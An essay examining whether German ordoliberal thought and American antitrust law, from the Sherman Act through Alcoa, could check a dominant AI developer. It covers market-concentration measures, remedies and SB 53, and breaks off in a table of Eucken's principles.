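# Can Ordoliberalism and American Anti-Monopoly Law Restrain a Dominant AI Developer?

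## Private power, transformative AI and the ways law can restrain a firm

Ordoliberalism is a school of German economic and legal thought that began in Freiburg in the 1930s. Its members wanted the state to set firm rules for markets so that no company could hold power over the others. American anti-monopoly law is older. It starts with the Sherman Act of 1890, a federal statute against trusts and monopolies, and has grown through later statutes and court decisions. People in both traditions objected to high prices, but they also feared that self-government would suffer if a few companies could dictate terms to everyone else.

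The companies they had in mind sold coal, steel, oil and rail transport. Some of the newest companies to raise similar concerns build artificial intelligence. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading developers, has said he is deeply uncomfortable with the "overnight" and accidental concentration of power in his own industry (Angelo, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, 2026). The older laws were aimed at *private power*, meaning the ability of a firm or group of firms to set terms for others who have no real alternative. Could a single AI developer gain an advantage that neither its rivals nor governments can check, and would those laws help?

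### Transformative AI and decisive advantage

The question matters most if AI becomes *transformative*, meaning that it changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy has used the term since 2016 and found that most people imagined much too small a change, so it charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. On these measures, the change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than those associated with the Black Death or the two world wars.

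Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal later defined transformative AI by its effect on productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), their paper *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* sets the threshold at productivity growth of at least three to five times the historical average. Productivity that grows by 1 per cent a year doubles in about 70 years; at 3 per cent it takes about 23 years, and at 5 per cent about 14. Both definitions depend on AI's effects, so a highly capable model could fail to meet them for a long time. Physical experiments, regulatory approval and slow adoption all limit what capable software can do, according to work by the economist Ben Jones that Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek summarise in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*.

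A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the best capability reached so far. Legislators need a criterion that is easier to measure, so *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also has yearly revenue above $500 million, counting its affiliates. Because fixed thresholds become outdated quickly, a state department must review the definitions every year. The statute uses "deploy" only for making a model available to outsiders. *Internal deployment* is a developer's own use of a model that it has not released, and large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from it. Internal deployment will come up often because a company can profit from a model that nobody outside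 can buy.

A *decisive advantage* is a lead so large that rivals and governments can no longer check whoever holds it. The idea goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2014 of advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study by Sytsma (2026) for the research organisation RAND, describes a milder, economic version, in which an early lead reinforces itself until the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in time. This can happen because strong AI speeds up the making of stronger AI. It can also happen more slowly, when wide use of AI brings in experience and profits, the profits pay for hardware, and the hardware allows still wider use. Sytsma modelled this process thousands of times with different assumptions, and the lead faded in some runs as the technology spread but compounded in others. A follower who acted while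 the gap was small did much better than one who acted late.

Sytsma's model, however, describes competition between whole economies, and its main version assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly. The first point matters more here because a company, unlike an economic bloc, is subject to a government that can tax it, sue it or take it over. A firm therefore needs more than an economic lead to gain a decisive advantage. Firms are also far from such a lead in income. None earns as much as 1 per cent of world output, according to *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, finds that the market for general-purpose models has been lively over the past three years, though it sees lasting risks elsewhere in the supply chain.

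### Economic and political advantage

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, follow the sociologist Max Weber and define power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it wants, even when others resist. This definition is broad, so for legal purposes it helps to separate two kinds of power. *Economic advantage* is a large share of income, or control of inputs that others need. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's products made up 83 per cent of the market for AI chips by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. *Political advantage* is power over law, information or force. A developer would have it if officials relied on its systems to draft rules, if most people got their news through its models, or if it could secretly steer the software that an army depends on.

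Economic advantage can turn into political advantage. Governments now depend on workers for taxes. 80,000 Hours argues that if AI companies paid most of the taxes instead, governments would have less incentive to look after everyone else. It also describes a fictional developer, Apex, which wins three of nine seats on a government council and supplies the council's AI systems. When the president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex and a rival 60 per cent of the country's AI computing power, the council forecasts that blocking it would cause economic collapse, and the proposal fails. The story isn't evidence that such an outcome is likely, but it shows how merger law could fail without any change to the statute.

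Political advantage can also arise without a monopoly. The Swiss think tank Avenir Suisse makes this point about Elon Musk, whose car company faces fierce competition and whose rocket company opened up a field previously reserved for the state. It argues that "competition law is the wrong tool" for such influence, and that a country instead needs constitutional checks and balances and transparency about lobbying and campaign finance. This is a serious objection to relying on anti-monopoly law to protect democracy, but it has less force against a developer whose political influence depends on customers and officials having no alternative.

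### Two traditions and one constitutional claim

Ordoliberals formed their views in Germany when cartels, agreements among firms to fix prices or divide up markets, were widespread. The political scientist Thomas Remington writes that cartels controlled all of the country's coal production and 90 per cent of its steel, and their opponents accused them of wielding power over the government too. The economist Walter Eucken and the lawyer Franz Böhm concluded that a free market does not stay free on its own. They wanted an *economic constitution*, a set of basic legal rules for how an economy is ordered, to create a *competitive order*, in which law keeps any participant from holding power over the others. Anselm Küsters, a Berlin researcher who has traced ordoliberal language through decades of European competition law, sums up their insight in *From market failure to a question of democracy*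 (Max Planck Institute for Legal History and Legal Theory, 2026) as "private power is just as dangerous as state power". He also draws a distinction that fits AI well, between the pricing power of the old monopolist and the behavioural power of a digital platform, whose algorithms determine what people see and whether they can get credit.

The American tradition grew out of anger at the trusts, combinations that put competing companies under one control. Congress passed the Sherman Act, named after Senator John Sherman, in 1890. Louis Brandeis, a lawyer who later sat on the Supreme Court, became the best-known critic of bigness in business. Unlike the German tradition, which began with a theory of the whole economy, the American one began with a short prohibition that judges interpreted case by case. The Act's central offence for a single firm is *monopolization*, which means gaining or keeping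 monopoly power by conduct other than competing on merit.

Both traditions apply a constitutional argument to private firms. Citizens of a free country divide and limit public power before anyone abuses it, whoever holds it. If a private firm can take away freedom as a state can, its power should be limited in the same way, however decent its managers are. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a study of human rights in the European Union, restates this argument for AI. It argues that concentrated power does most harm where people cannot understand a decision, negotiate conditions, change providers or obtain review. Low prices do not solve these problems.

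### Market power and how to measure concentration

Courts and agencies spend most of their time on a narrower idea, *market power*, which is the ability to hold prices above, or quality below, what competition would allow. Almost every business has a little of it. Monopoly power is a stronger form, which the US Supreme Court defines as "the power to control prices or exclude competition", a definition the US Department of Justice cites. No exact boundary separates the two, but where courts have found monopoly power, the firm's market share has been at least 50 per cent and usually well above that, according to the department.

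A firm's market share, its percentage of all sales in a market, can be a misleading measure of its power. The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp explains that it is a good guide only when the firm could raise the market price by selling less. Even a large share gives little power if rivals can quickly expand to fill the gap or buyers can easily switch to another product.

To describe a whole market, economists use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. They square each firm's percentage share and add up the results. A single firm with the entire market scores 10,000, and a crowd of small firms of similar size scores close to zero, as US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) sets out. Squaring gives extra weight to the large firms. Take a market of four:

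| Situation | Shares (%) | Calculation | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 | 3,000 |
| The two smallest merge | 40, 30, 30 | 1,600 + 900 + 900 | 3,400 |
| No merger, but the leader wins customers | 70, 10, 10, 10 | 4,900 + 100 + 100 + 100 | 5,200 |

A merger of firms with shares *a* and *b* adds 2*ab* points to the index, here 2 × 20 × 10 = 400. Under the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the 2023 Merger Guidelines, a market above 1,800 points is highly concentrated, and officials presume that a merger is unlawful if it leaves the market above that line and adds more than 100 points. They also presume this if the merged firm has more than 30 per cent of the market and the index rises by more than 100. The companies may try to rebut the presumption. The merger in the table easily meets the first test but just misses the second,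 since the merged firm's share is exactly 30 per cent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the other federal antitrust agency, announced that its chair, Andrew Ferguson, has kept these guidelines in effect. FTC staff use them to assess AI deals, as Brown reported in *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals* (2026).

In the last row of the table, concentration rises by 2,200 points, more than five times as much as in the merger, yet the merger rules don't apply because no firm has bought another. The same would be true of a developer that pulled ahead through its own research. If it kept its best model for internal use, the index might not change at all, since a model without customers has no market share.

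### What the state can order a firm to do

Fines are the most familiar sanction. Competition authorities around the world imposed $7.7 billion of them in 2025, up from $6.7 billion the year before, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Global antitrust enforcement report* (2026). The European Commission accounted for $4.5 billion and the United States for only $1.6 million. Fines usually come with conduct orders, which require a firm to stop or adopt a practice. A firm may also offer commitments to settle the case. These remedies leave the firm whole, with the same assets and the same reasons to misbehave.

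A *structural remedy* splits a firm or bars it from a line of business. The OECD describes such remedies as generally one-off measures to restore a competitive market. Once the firm has sold a division, for example, the authority has little left to supervise. An *access remedy* leaves the firm intact but makes it license, share or supply something to rivals on set terms. An AI developer might have to rent out computing capacity or open a model to competing businesses. Someone then has to set the price and settle disputes for years.

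The European Commission commissioned a review of 20 years of its antitrust remedies, and *Fixing the Fix* (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2025) reports the results. Firms formally complied with most of the orders, but fewer than half of the remedies fully restored competition. Sales of assets always went through and generally worked, while price commitments and access duties did worse. The comparison favours break-ups but overstates their advantage, because authorities tend to order a sale where a business has parts that are easy to separate. A company built around one model and one research staff may have no such parts.

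*Public utility regulation* leaves the monopoly in place but sets its prices, its duties to serve and how it must treat customers. The United States has long regulated electricity this way, on the theory that one network can supply a district more cheaply than two. *Single Firm Conduct* describes an arrangement in which an energy company gets the exclusive right to serve a territory and in return submits to a state commission. Under public ownership, the state goes further and owns the asset, either by taking over the dominant firm or by building a public alternative and leaving the private firm alone. California took a modest step toward a public alternative in SB 53, which sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster.

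### Five questions for every tool

These tools come from different countries and centuries, so it helps to ask the same questions about each: what triggers it, what it lets the state do, how long it takes, who must be strong enough to enforce it, and what its drawbacks are.

The *trigger* is what someone must show before a rule lets the state act against a firm, and for AI it may be the hardest part. *Single Firm Conduct* explains that the accuser in a monopolization case must prove that the firm has monopoly power and that it acquired or kept that power wilfully, rather than through a superior product, business skill or historical accident. If a developer wins by building the best model, the accuser may never be able to prove the second condition. Merger law requires only a transaction and some calculations. SB 53 requires even less, since a large enough training run brings a company under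 the statute without any suspicion of wrongdoing.

However, laws that are easy to trigger often grant weak powers. California's SB 53 requires safety plans and incident reports from developers and sets civil penalties for violations, but it does not let the state limit how large a developer may grow. American courts can break up a company in a monopolization case, but only after a long inquiry into its conduct.

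Sytsma finds that delayed remedies work less well than early ones and warns that the window for action "may be shorter than traditional policy cycles allow". Merger review has an advantage because officials can stop a deal before it closes. A suit over past conduct begins when the firm already has power, and the firm keeps growing during the litigation.

Enforcement also requires people secure enough in their jobs to offend the firm and, at times, the politicians who like it. A Supreme Court decision has weakened the FTC's independence and left it as beholden to the White House as the Department of Justice is, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*. A president may find that useful for restraining a developer or for protecting one the president depends on.

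Some of the remedies in the Commission's review arguably left markets worse off. Breaking up a developer could also lose the savings that come with size. Concentrated control might even reduce other dangers from AI, a possibility 80,000 Hours lists among the arguments against its own position. If one careful company is easier to watch than ten hurried ones, a policy that creates ten reduces safety, and its proponents have to explain why its benefits justify the added risk.

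## American law against trusts and monopolies, 1890 to 1945

### Why Americans feared the trusts

John Sherman told the Senate about an oil refiner named George Rice when he asked it to pass his bill against the trusts on 21 March 1890. Rice shipped oil on the same Ohio railway as the much larger Standard Oil Company. After Standard Oil threatened to build a pipeline and take its business away from the railway, the railway agreed to carry Standard Oil's oil for 10 cents a barrel, charge Rice 35 cents, and give Standard Oil 25 of Rice's 35 cents.

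Sherman expected trusts to raise prices, but in his speech, printed in the Congressional Record, he also compared their power to a king's. He argued that Americans who would not submit to an emperor should not submit to an "autocrat of trade" either. He praised corporations as long as anyone could form one on the same terms. He wanted to protect "industrial liberty", the right of everyone to work, produce and ship goods on equal conditions.

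Sherman read out a recent Michigan judgment involving the Diamond Match Company, which had absorbed or bought off 31 manufacturers, nearly all the match-makers in the country, and closed all but about 13 of their factories. One judge held that it was "no answer" to say that matches had become cheaper, because the company could raise the price whenever it liked. The chief justice doubted that free government could last long where corporations accumulated so much money. Sherman warned that Congress must heed the public's appeal or "be ready for the socialist, the communist, and the nihilist". Similarly, according to the encyclopedia article *Sherman Anti-Trust Act*, President Grover Cleveland had told Congress in the late 1880s that corporations were becoming "the people's masters".

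State courts could already cancel such arrangements, but only within their own borders, and the trusts operated in many states. Sherman wanted federal courts to do the same nationally. He also wanted them to judge a combination by its tendency, because he thought nobody could prove what a corporation intended.

### The Sherman Act and Standard Oil

Senators George Hoar and George Edmunds revised the bill considerably before it passed. Section 1 of the Act prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade" between states or with foreign countries. A violation requires at least two parties. A good motive does not excuse the worst agreements, such as price-fixing, and this matters for any pact among AI developers to slow down for safety. Section 2, which also applies to a single firm, makes it a crime to "monopolize, or attempt to monopolize" any part of that trade.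 The original penalty under either section was a fine of up to $5,000, up to a year in prison, or both, and the government could also ask a court to stop the violation. Congress defined neither offence, and Sherman, who had admitted that he could not draw a precise line between lawful and unlawful combinations, left that to the judges.

The most famous case was against Standard Oil. The Supreme Court Historical Society's *Standard Oil Company v. United States (1911)* (2025) recounts how John D. Rockefeller founded the company in Cleveland in 1870 and drove smaller refiners out of business. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Standard Oil Company of New Jersey et al. v. The United States* (1911), the government alleged that Rockefeller's group had acquired all but three or four of Cleveland's 35 to 40 refineries by 1872. It also alleged that the group used its size to get cheaper freight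 than its rivals, took control of the pipelines, and came to handle 90 per cent of the oil business.

In 1882 the owners of Standard Oil transferred the shares of 40 companies to nine trustees. Ohio's highest court declared this trust void in 1892, and the trustees then moved the shares of 64 companies into 20 others that they still controlled. In 1899 they brought all the companies under a New Jersey corporation. The government accused Standard Oil of cutting prices only where a rival was selling, spying on competitors, and running companies that it falsely presented as independent.

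The government sued Standard Oil in November 1906 and won its final victory in May 1911, after both sides had filled 23 volumes with evidence. The Court had earlier applied the word "every" in section 1 literally to agreements among railways, but almost any contract restrains somebody's trade to some degree. Chief Justice Edward White held that the Act covers only undue or unreasonable restraints and that judges must decide case by case which ones those are, an approach lawyers call the *rule of reason*. He had held this view for years before a majority accepted it, according to the encyclopedia entry *Standard Oil Company v. United States*. Justice John Marshall Harlan agreed that Standard Oil had broken the law but accused his colleagues of rewriting it. He recalled that people in 1890 had feared "another kind of slavery", to capital in a few hands.

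Standard Oil still lost under White's test. The joining of so many companies under one owner created a presumption that the owners meant to shut others out, and their conduct over four decades confirmed it. White also pointed out that the Act contains no "direct prohibition against monopoly in the concrete". Section 2 instead prohibits the activity of *monopolizing*. The government's lawyers had warned against reading the section too narrowly, because if courts could punish only unlawful methods, a company that took over its industry before anyone sued "would be beyond the reach of the law".

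The Court ordered the New Jersey company to distribute the shares of its subsidiaries to its own stockholders within six months, and forbade them to rebuild the combination. That left 34 companies, the New Jersey parent and 33 others. The firm was unusually easy to divide because it already consisted of separate companies with their own refineries, pipelines and sales districts. But each stockholder received shares in every subsidiary, so at first the same people owned all the companies.

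### Brandeis on size, dependence and self-government

Louis Brandeis thought the trouble began earlier, with size itself. As a lawyer, he had worked on subjects including trusts, railways, insurance and finance (Mason, 1932, *Mr. Justice Brandeis and the Constitution*). In *Other People's Money* (1914), he described how a few investment bankers used the public's savings to gain influence over railways, manufacturers and other banks. These bankers sat on the boards of companies that dealt with one another, so they could act for both sides of a deal.

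Brandeis (1933) set out his fullest argument in *Dissent of Justice Louis Brandeis*, from the U.S. Supreme Court case *Louis K. Liggett Co. v. Lee* (1933). Florida charged a yearly licence fee of $5 for a single store and more for each extra store in a chain, to protect independent shopkeepers. Thirteen corporations sued, one of which ran nearly 16,000 stores across the country. A majority of the Court struck down the disputed part of the law, but Brandeis would have upheld it against corporations.

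Brandeis based his argument on legal history. For most of the nineteenth century, states limited how much capital a business corporation could have. New York's limit was $2 million until 1881 and $5 million until 1890. States also generally barred one corporation from owning shares in another. New Jersey then relaxed its rules to earn fees from company charters, businesses moved their legal homes there, and the bigger states loosened their own rules to avoid losing the revenue. Brandeis called this a race "not of diligence but of laxity". He argued that since states had made giant companies possible by changing the law, they could change it back.

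Brandeis also argued that size makes many people dependent on a few. The owner of a small firm runs it and lives with the results. In a giant company, thousands of scattered shareholders own the business but a few managers control it, and the old checks on misuse disappear. Brandeis cited research showing that 200 companies directly controlled about a quarter of the national wealth and that a few hundred people dominated all 200. Their decisions governed the jobs and savings of vast numbers of people who had no say in them. He attributed to Florida's citizens the view that chain stores were turning independent tradesmen into clerks and draining smaller towns of money and hope.

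Dependence, in turn, damages self-government. Brandeis described a widespread belief, which he evidently shared, that taking part in business decisions helps people develop the judgement that liberty requires. Employees who only carry out orders get little of that practice, while their employers can grow strong enough to "dominate the state". He concluded that a state may limit a company's size, as it limits the weight of trucks, even if the company has cheated nobody. It might do so through a ban, a tax, utility-style regulation or public enterprise, though he preferred co-operatives.

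The weak point in Brandeis's argument is the inference from size to dependence. He accepted that Florida's independent grocers had begun to buy goods together and were catching up with the chains, but replied that citizens may choose the institutions they want without first proving an economic need. This answered the constitutional question well, but it does not show that a shopper with a chain store and a grocer on the same street depends on either of them. Dependence is more plausible when a company's customers have no alternative, and such a company need not be large.

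### Dispersing power or supervising it

Theodore Roosevelt, president from 1901 to 1909, also feared private power. In a 1907 speech, he promised to use national power against "the predatory man of wealth" (dwkcommentaries, *President Theodore Roosevelt’s “Decoration Day” Speech About the Railroads (May 30, 1907)*). By 1912, when he ran for president again, he regarded large companies as a permanent and often useful part of modern industry, and wanted a strong federal commission to supervise them. Brandeis, who advised Roosevelt's opponent Woodrow Wilson, thought that many trusts owed their position to abuses rather than efficiency, and that officials could not be relied on to control companies so powerful. He wanted the law to keep markets open so that officials would have less to control.

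Wilson won, and Congress passed two statutes in 1914. The Clayton Act restricted particular practices, as Brandeis wished: discriminatory pricing, contracts that kept customers from buying from competitors, purchases of a competitor's shares, and the sharing of directors between competing companies. The Federal Trade Commission Act was closer to Roosevelt's idea. It created a permanent agency with power to order companies to stop "unfair methods of competition".

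Under the Clayton Act, the accuser no longer had to show that a monopoly existed for most of these practices, only that the conduct might substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. In 1966 the U.S. Supreme Court described the basic purpose of both the Sherman and Clayton Acts as preventing economic concentration by keeping many small competitors in business. The Clayton Act's merger rule covered purchases of shares but not of factories and other assets, a large gap that Congress did not close until 1950.

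### Regulating businesses that customers cannot avoid

By then Americans had a second way of dealing with private power, price regulation, which was older than the Sherman Act. Midwestern farmers had to send their grain through the elevators and warehouses of Chicago, where nine firms acting together fixed the storage charges, according to the University of Groningen's *Supreme Court Case*. Illinois set maximum charges. An elevator owner named Munn argued that the state was taking his property without due process of law, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him in 1877 by seven votes to two, according to Oxford University Press. The decision, *Munn v. Illinois*, relied on an English principle more than two centuries old, that property "affected with a public interest" is no longer purely private. Illinois could limit the charges because the public had to use the warehouses, and it did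 not have to prove a conspiracy.

The same reasoning applied to railways, but in 1886 the Court barred states from regulating lines that crossed state borders. That decision led to the creation of the federal Interstate Commerce Commission, according to the encyclopedia article *Munn V. Illinois (1877)*. The Hepburn Act of 1906 let the commission set maximum railway rates. Melville Ingalls, a railway chairman, named the Hepburn Act and the Sherman Act as the chief examples of "the greatest menace to American business and banking interests", according to dwkcommentaries' *Reactions to the Hepburn Act Regarding Railroads’ Freight Rates, July-December 1906*. The Democratic politician William Jennings Bryan thought the Hepburn Act did not go far enough.

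This approach had a weakness in the electricity industry. A state commission could control the rates of a local power company, but a holding company in another state might own that company, and another holding company might own the first. Suppose that half of a company's shares are enough to control it, and that three holding companies are stacked above a power company worth $160 million. The lowest needs $80 million of the power company's shares, the next needs $40 million of the lowest's shares, and the third needs $20 million of the second's. An investor can then control all four companies by owning $10 million of the third's shares. Those in control could charge the power company inflated fees for services, which its customers paid through their bills.

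Congress responded with the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935. The Act required the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, to limit each holding company, with some exceptions, to a single connected utility system. It allowed no more than two layers of holding companies above an operating company. Owners had to sell any holdings that did not meet these limits. The process took many years and survived a Supreme Court challenge. Congress repealed the Act in 2005.

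The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 may be the most useful American precedent of the period for restraining a dominant AI developer, because it let the Securities and Exchange Commission break up a group because of its structure, without proving that it had monopolized anything. But the politics were unusual, since Congress acted after several pyramids of utility holding companies had collapsed in the Depression and ruined many small investors.

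### Did the early laws disperse power?

Brandeis's own figures suggest that the antitrust laws did not disperse much economic power. Forty-three years after the Sherman Act, 200 companies held a quarter of the country's wealth. He also reported that in the first seven months of 1899 New Jersey chartered 1,336 corporations with a combined authorised capital of more than $2 billion. Section 1 of the Act may even have encouraged concentration, since competitors who could no longer agree on prices could still merge.

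Some critics doubt that Congress meant to disperse power. One senator complained during the debates that his colleagues only wanted a bill with a title about punishing trusts. According to the Rutherford B. Hayes Presidential Library's *John Sherman and the Politics of Economic Change*, early twentieth-century Progressive and Marxist historians associated politicians of Sherman's time with corruption and indifference to the public interest. Robert Bradley argued in 1990 that the Sherman Act helped less efficient firms against better ones and distracted voters from the tariff, which sheltered American producers from foreign competition. DBx (2022), a blogger who quotes Bradley with approval, calls it "terribly mistaken" to presume that Congress wanted to protect consumers.

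The tariff criticism is stronger against Congress than against Sherman's speech. Sherman said that if the tariff helped a trust, Congress should change it promptly and let in competition from the whole world, but Congress raised tariffs later that year. As for dispersal, the courts did dissolve Standard Oil and several railway combinations, and nobody knows how many others the threat of a lawsuit prevented. The law could undo some combinations but had little effect on companies that were simply large.

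### Alcoa and the monopoly won on merit

The government tested that limit in 1937, when it sued the Aluminum Company of America, or Alcoa, the only American producer of newly made aluminium. EBSCO's *Alcoa Is Convicted of Violating the Sherman Antitrust Act* traces the monopoly to patents, a market that Alcoa had to build up itself, and production costs that favoured one large firm. Alcoa had also made power companies promise not to supply other aluminium producers, until a 1912 court order ended several of its restrictive agreements. The trial judge found for Alcoa in all respects, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York in *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1950). Too few Supreme Court justices were eligible to hear the appeal, so it went to a panel that included Judge Learned Hand.

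Hand (1945), in *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America*, first had to decide how much of the market Alcoa held. The answer depended on whether to count recycled scrap, and whether to count the metal that Alcoa kept to make its own products:

| Scrap | Metal Alcoa used itself | Alcoa's share | Hand's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted | Left out | about 33% | Not a monopoly |
| Counted | Counted | about 64% | Doubtful |
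| Left out | Counted | over 90% | A monopoly |

Hand chose the last calculation. Most scrap had started as Alcoa's own metal, so the company had influenced the supply of scrap when it decided how much to produce. The metal Alcoa used itself also affected the market, because every product made from it reduced how much metal other manufacturers needed to buy. If an AI developer deployed a model only internally and sold software or designs the model made, a court that followed Hand on this second point might count that internal use towards the developer's market share.

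Alcoa had earned only about 10 per cent on its capital, but Hand held that this did not excuse its monopoly. Congress, he wrote, "did not condone 'good trusts' and condemn 'bad' ones; it forbad all". He added that Congress might prefer many small producers to a few large ones for social and moral reasons, even at some economic cost. No other leading American decision of the period came as close to Brandeis's views.

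Hand then made an exception for a firm that had a monopoly "thrust upon it", for example because the market had room for only one efficient plant, or because one competitor outlasted the rest through "superior skill, foresight and industry". The winner of a fair contest, he wrote, "must not be turned upon when he wins". He held that Alcoa did not qualify, because it had raised its output almost eightfold between 1912 and 1934 and kept adding capacity before anyone else could enter. Although he assumed that Alcoa had behaved honourably since 1912, he could think of "no more effective exclusion" than to meet each newcomer with new plants already in place.

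The ruling came eight years after the suit began, and the courts never split up Alcoa's American business. Its new competitors, Reynolds and Kaiser, grew by taking over aluminium plants that the federal government had built during the war.

Later judges used a simpler test, which the U.S. Supreme Court set out in its 1966 ruling against Grinnell, a maker of sprinklers. The test requires that a company have monopoly power and that it gained or kept that power through wilful conduct, rather than just through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". Grinnell controlled three companies with 87 per cent of the market for a certain kind of burglar and fire alarm service. They had bought some 30 alarm businesses and divided territories among themselves. This conduct was so blatant that the Court did not have to explain how to distinguish skilful competition from exclusion.

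In a hypothetical market, three AI developers have 40, 35 and 25 per cent of sales. The first discovers a better way to train models. Its next model does the same work at half the cost, and within two years it has 92 per cent of the market. It has bought no rival, made no deal with one, and imposed no conditions on its customers or suppliers. Section 1 does not apply because there is no agreement, and the Clayton Act does not apply because there was no merger or restrictive contract. The firm has monopoly power, but Section 2 does not apply because it gained that power with a superior product. The developer could double its price without breaking these laws, even if its customers depended on it completely.

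A court could find the missing exclusionary conduct if the developer made electricity companies promise not to supply its rivals' data centres, as Alcoa once did with its power suppliers. The case would be harder if the developer kept building data centres well ahead of demand, so that no newcomer could catch up. Hand's reasoning would allow a court to treat that as exclusion, but the developer would argue that it was business acumen under the Grinnell test, and might well win.

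## The German ordoliberal theory of private power, 1928 to 1952

### Cartels that the courts enforced

On 4 February 1897, seven years after the US Congress made agreements in restraint of trade a crime, Germany's highest court, the Reichsgericht, held that a manufacturer had to honour such an agreement. An association of wood pulp producers in Saxony had sued a member to enforce the association's rules, whose stated purpose was to prevent "harmful competition" and obtain reasonable prices. The court ruled for the association even though the Trade Code of 1869 had opened every trade to everyone. *Cartel Control* (Kronstein and Leighton 2025), first published in 1946, translates the judges' reasoning. The judges argued that the public also suffers if prices fall so far that an industry can no longer earn a profit. They also reasoned that parliament itself often raised prices through tariffs,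 so producers who joined forces to stop underselling could hardly be acting against the public interest.

Many German economists agreed. They had blamed the bankruptcies of the long depression between 1873 and 1894 on excessive competition, and they saw cartels as a remedy. According to ProMarket, an online magazine on competition policy, Germany had about 700 cartels in 1914 and about 2,500 in 1930. The First World War caused part of this growth by breaking up international markets. But the ruling made cartels far more stable, because a member could no longer leave against the others' wishes.

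In November 1923 the German government issued a decree against the abuse of economic power. It left cartels legal and created a Cartel Court to supervise them. The economics minister could seek to dissolve a cartel, but all eight dissolution cases up to October 1926 ended in compromise. Members could leave a cartel that unreasonably restricted their economic freedom, but in 1924 the court turned away a member who objected to high prices, because he had not alleged that they were "unethically high". A cartel needed a licence to boycott an outsider. The court refused one to the steel cartel in 1927, noting that many wholesalers had joined only because they feared retaliation. By 1935 the court held that a cartel must be free to put all necessary pressure on firms that declined to join.

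By then the state itself was forcing firms into cartels, under a power that Hitler's government gave the economics minister in July 1933. Kronstein and Leighton argue that the Cartel Court had begun to yield to business pressure well before the dictatorship. The 1924 ruling supports their argument, though their clearest examples involving boycotts date from after 1933.

### How freedom of contract can destroy itself

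Franz Böhm knew the 1923 decree from working in the cartel department of the economics ministry. In 1928 he published an essay, "The Problem of Private Power," in a legal journal, and in 1933 a book whose title Ordnungspolitisches Portal's *Literature on Ordnungspolitik* translates as *Competition and Monopoly War*. He wanted to show that the Reichsgericht had misunderstood freedom of contract.

Böhm began with the reforms of the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, which abolished feudal privileges and gave everyone the same standing in private law. But equal standing protects a buyer only if there is someone else to buy from. If pulp makers use their freedom of contract to promise one another not to undercut a price, a paper mill that signed nothing loses its alternatives. The pulp makers lose some freedom too, since a court will hold each of them to the promise. Böhm's colleague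 Walter Eucken concluded that freedom of contract cannot include the freedom to make contracts that restrict or abolish it. Böhm appealed to a maxim of Roman law, that private agreements cannot change public law. He thought a society that chooses a competitive economy has made a constitutional decision, and that a few firms cannot exempt themselves from it, just as neighbours cannot exempt one another from the criminal law.

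Böhm also distinguished two kinds of behavior commonly called competition. In *performance competition*, firms try to serve customers better. In *impediment competition*, they try to keep rivals from reaching customers, through boycotts, exclusive contracts, loyalty rebates or below-cost prices. Vanberg (2004) explains in *The Freiburg School* that Böhm saw the essence of economic power as an inferior supplier's ability to keep customers away from better offers. Performance competition removes that ability, and Böhm later called it the most ingenious instrument in history for taking power away.

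Some defenders of free markets rejected the ordoliberal view of private power. The American libertarian Murray Rothbard considered a cartel a voluntary contract, as legitimate as a sale. Ludwig von Mises, the Austrian economist whose views Rothbard followed, clashed with Eucken over monopoly at a 1949 meeting of the Mont Pèlerin Society, an association of liberal scholars. A milder objection is that the state need not ban cartels, because courts could refuse to enforce the agreements and wait for members to break them.

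Austria's courts more or less refused to enforce cartel agreements, yet by 1902 the country still had more than fifty cartels of national importance. Members rarely sued to get out, because the others would boycott them. This is fairly strong evidence that refusing enforcement is not enough to prevent cartels, but it does not show that cartels thrive without any help from the state. Eucken thought that many German cartels would disappear at once if the government abolished tariffs. The political economist Razeen Sally, whom Vanberg quotes, faults the Freiburg scholars for overestimating how often monopolies arise spontaneously.

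### The economic constitution and its principles

In 1936 Böhm, Eucken and Hans Großmann-Doerth, a lawyer who had studied the rules that businesses write for themselves, issued a manifesto called "Our Task". They complained that lawyers and economists no longer influenced major decisions of economic policy. They blamed the German Historical School, whose leading figure, Gustav von Schmoller, had in their view left scholars without firm principles for judging an economy. Every practical question of law and economic policy, they wrote, "must be keyed to the idea of the economic constitution". This constitution was spread across several areas of law, including bankruptcy, property, labour and administrative law, because a ban on cartels would achieve little if company law or patent law kept encouraging firms to combine.

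Eucken worked out the contents in *Principles of Economic Policy*, which appeared in 1952, two years after his death. He listed seven *constitutive* principles, which create a competitive order:

| Constitutive principle | What it does |
|---|---|
| Working prices | Keeps prices free to show what is scarce. Eucken treated this as the test for every other policy. |
| Stable money | Stops swings in bank lending and the money supply from distorting prices. |
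| Open markets | Lets newcomers in. It rules out import bans by the state and also boycotts and exclusive deals by firms. |
| Private property | Leaves plans and investments to many separate owners, whom competition keeps in check. |
| Freedom of contract | Lets people choose whom to deal with, but not agree to take that choice away from others. |
| Liability | Makes whoever profits from a decision also bear its losses, which discourages reckless expansion and takeovers. |
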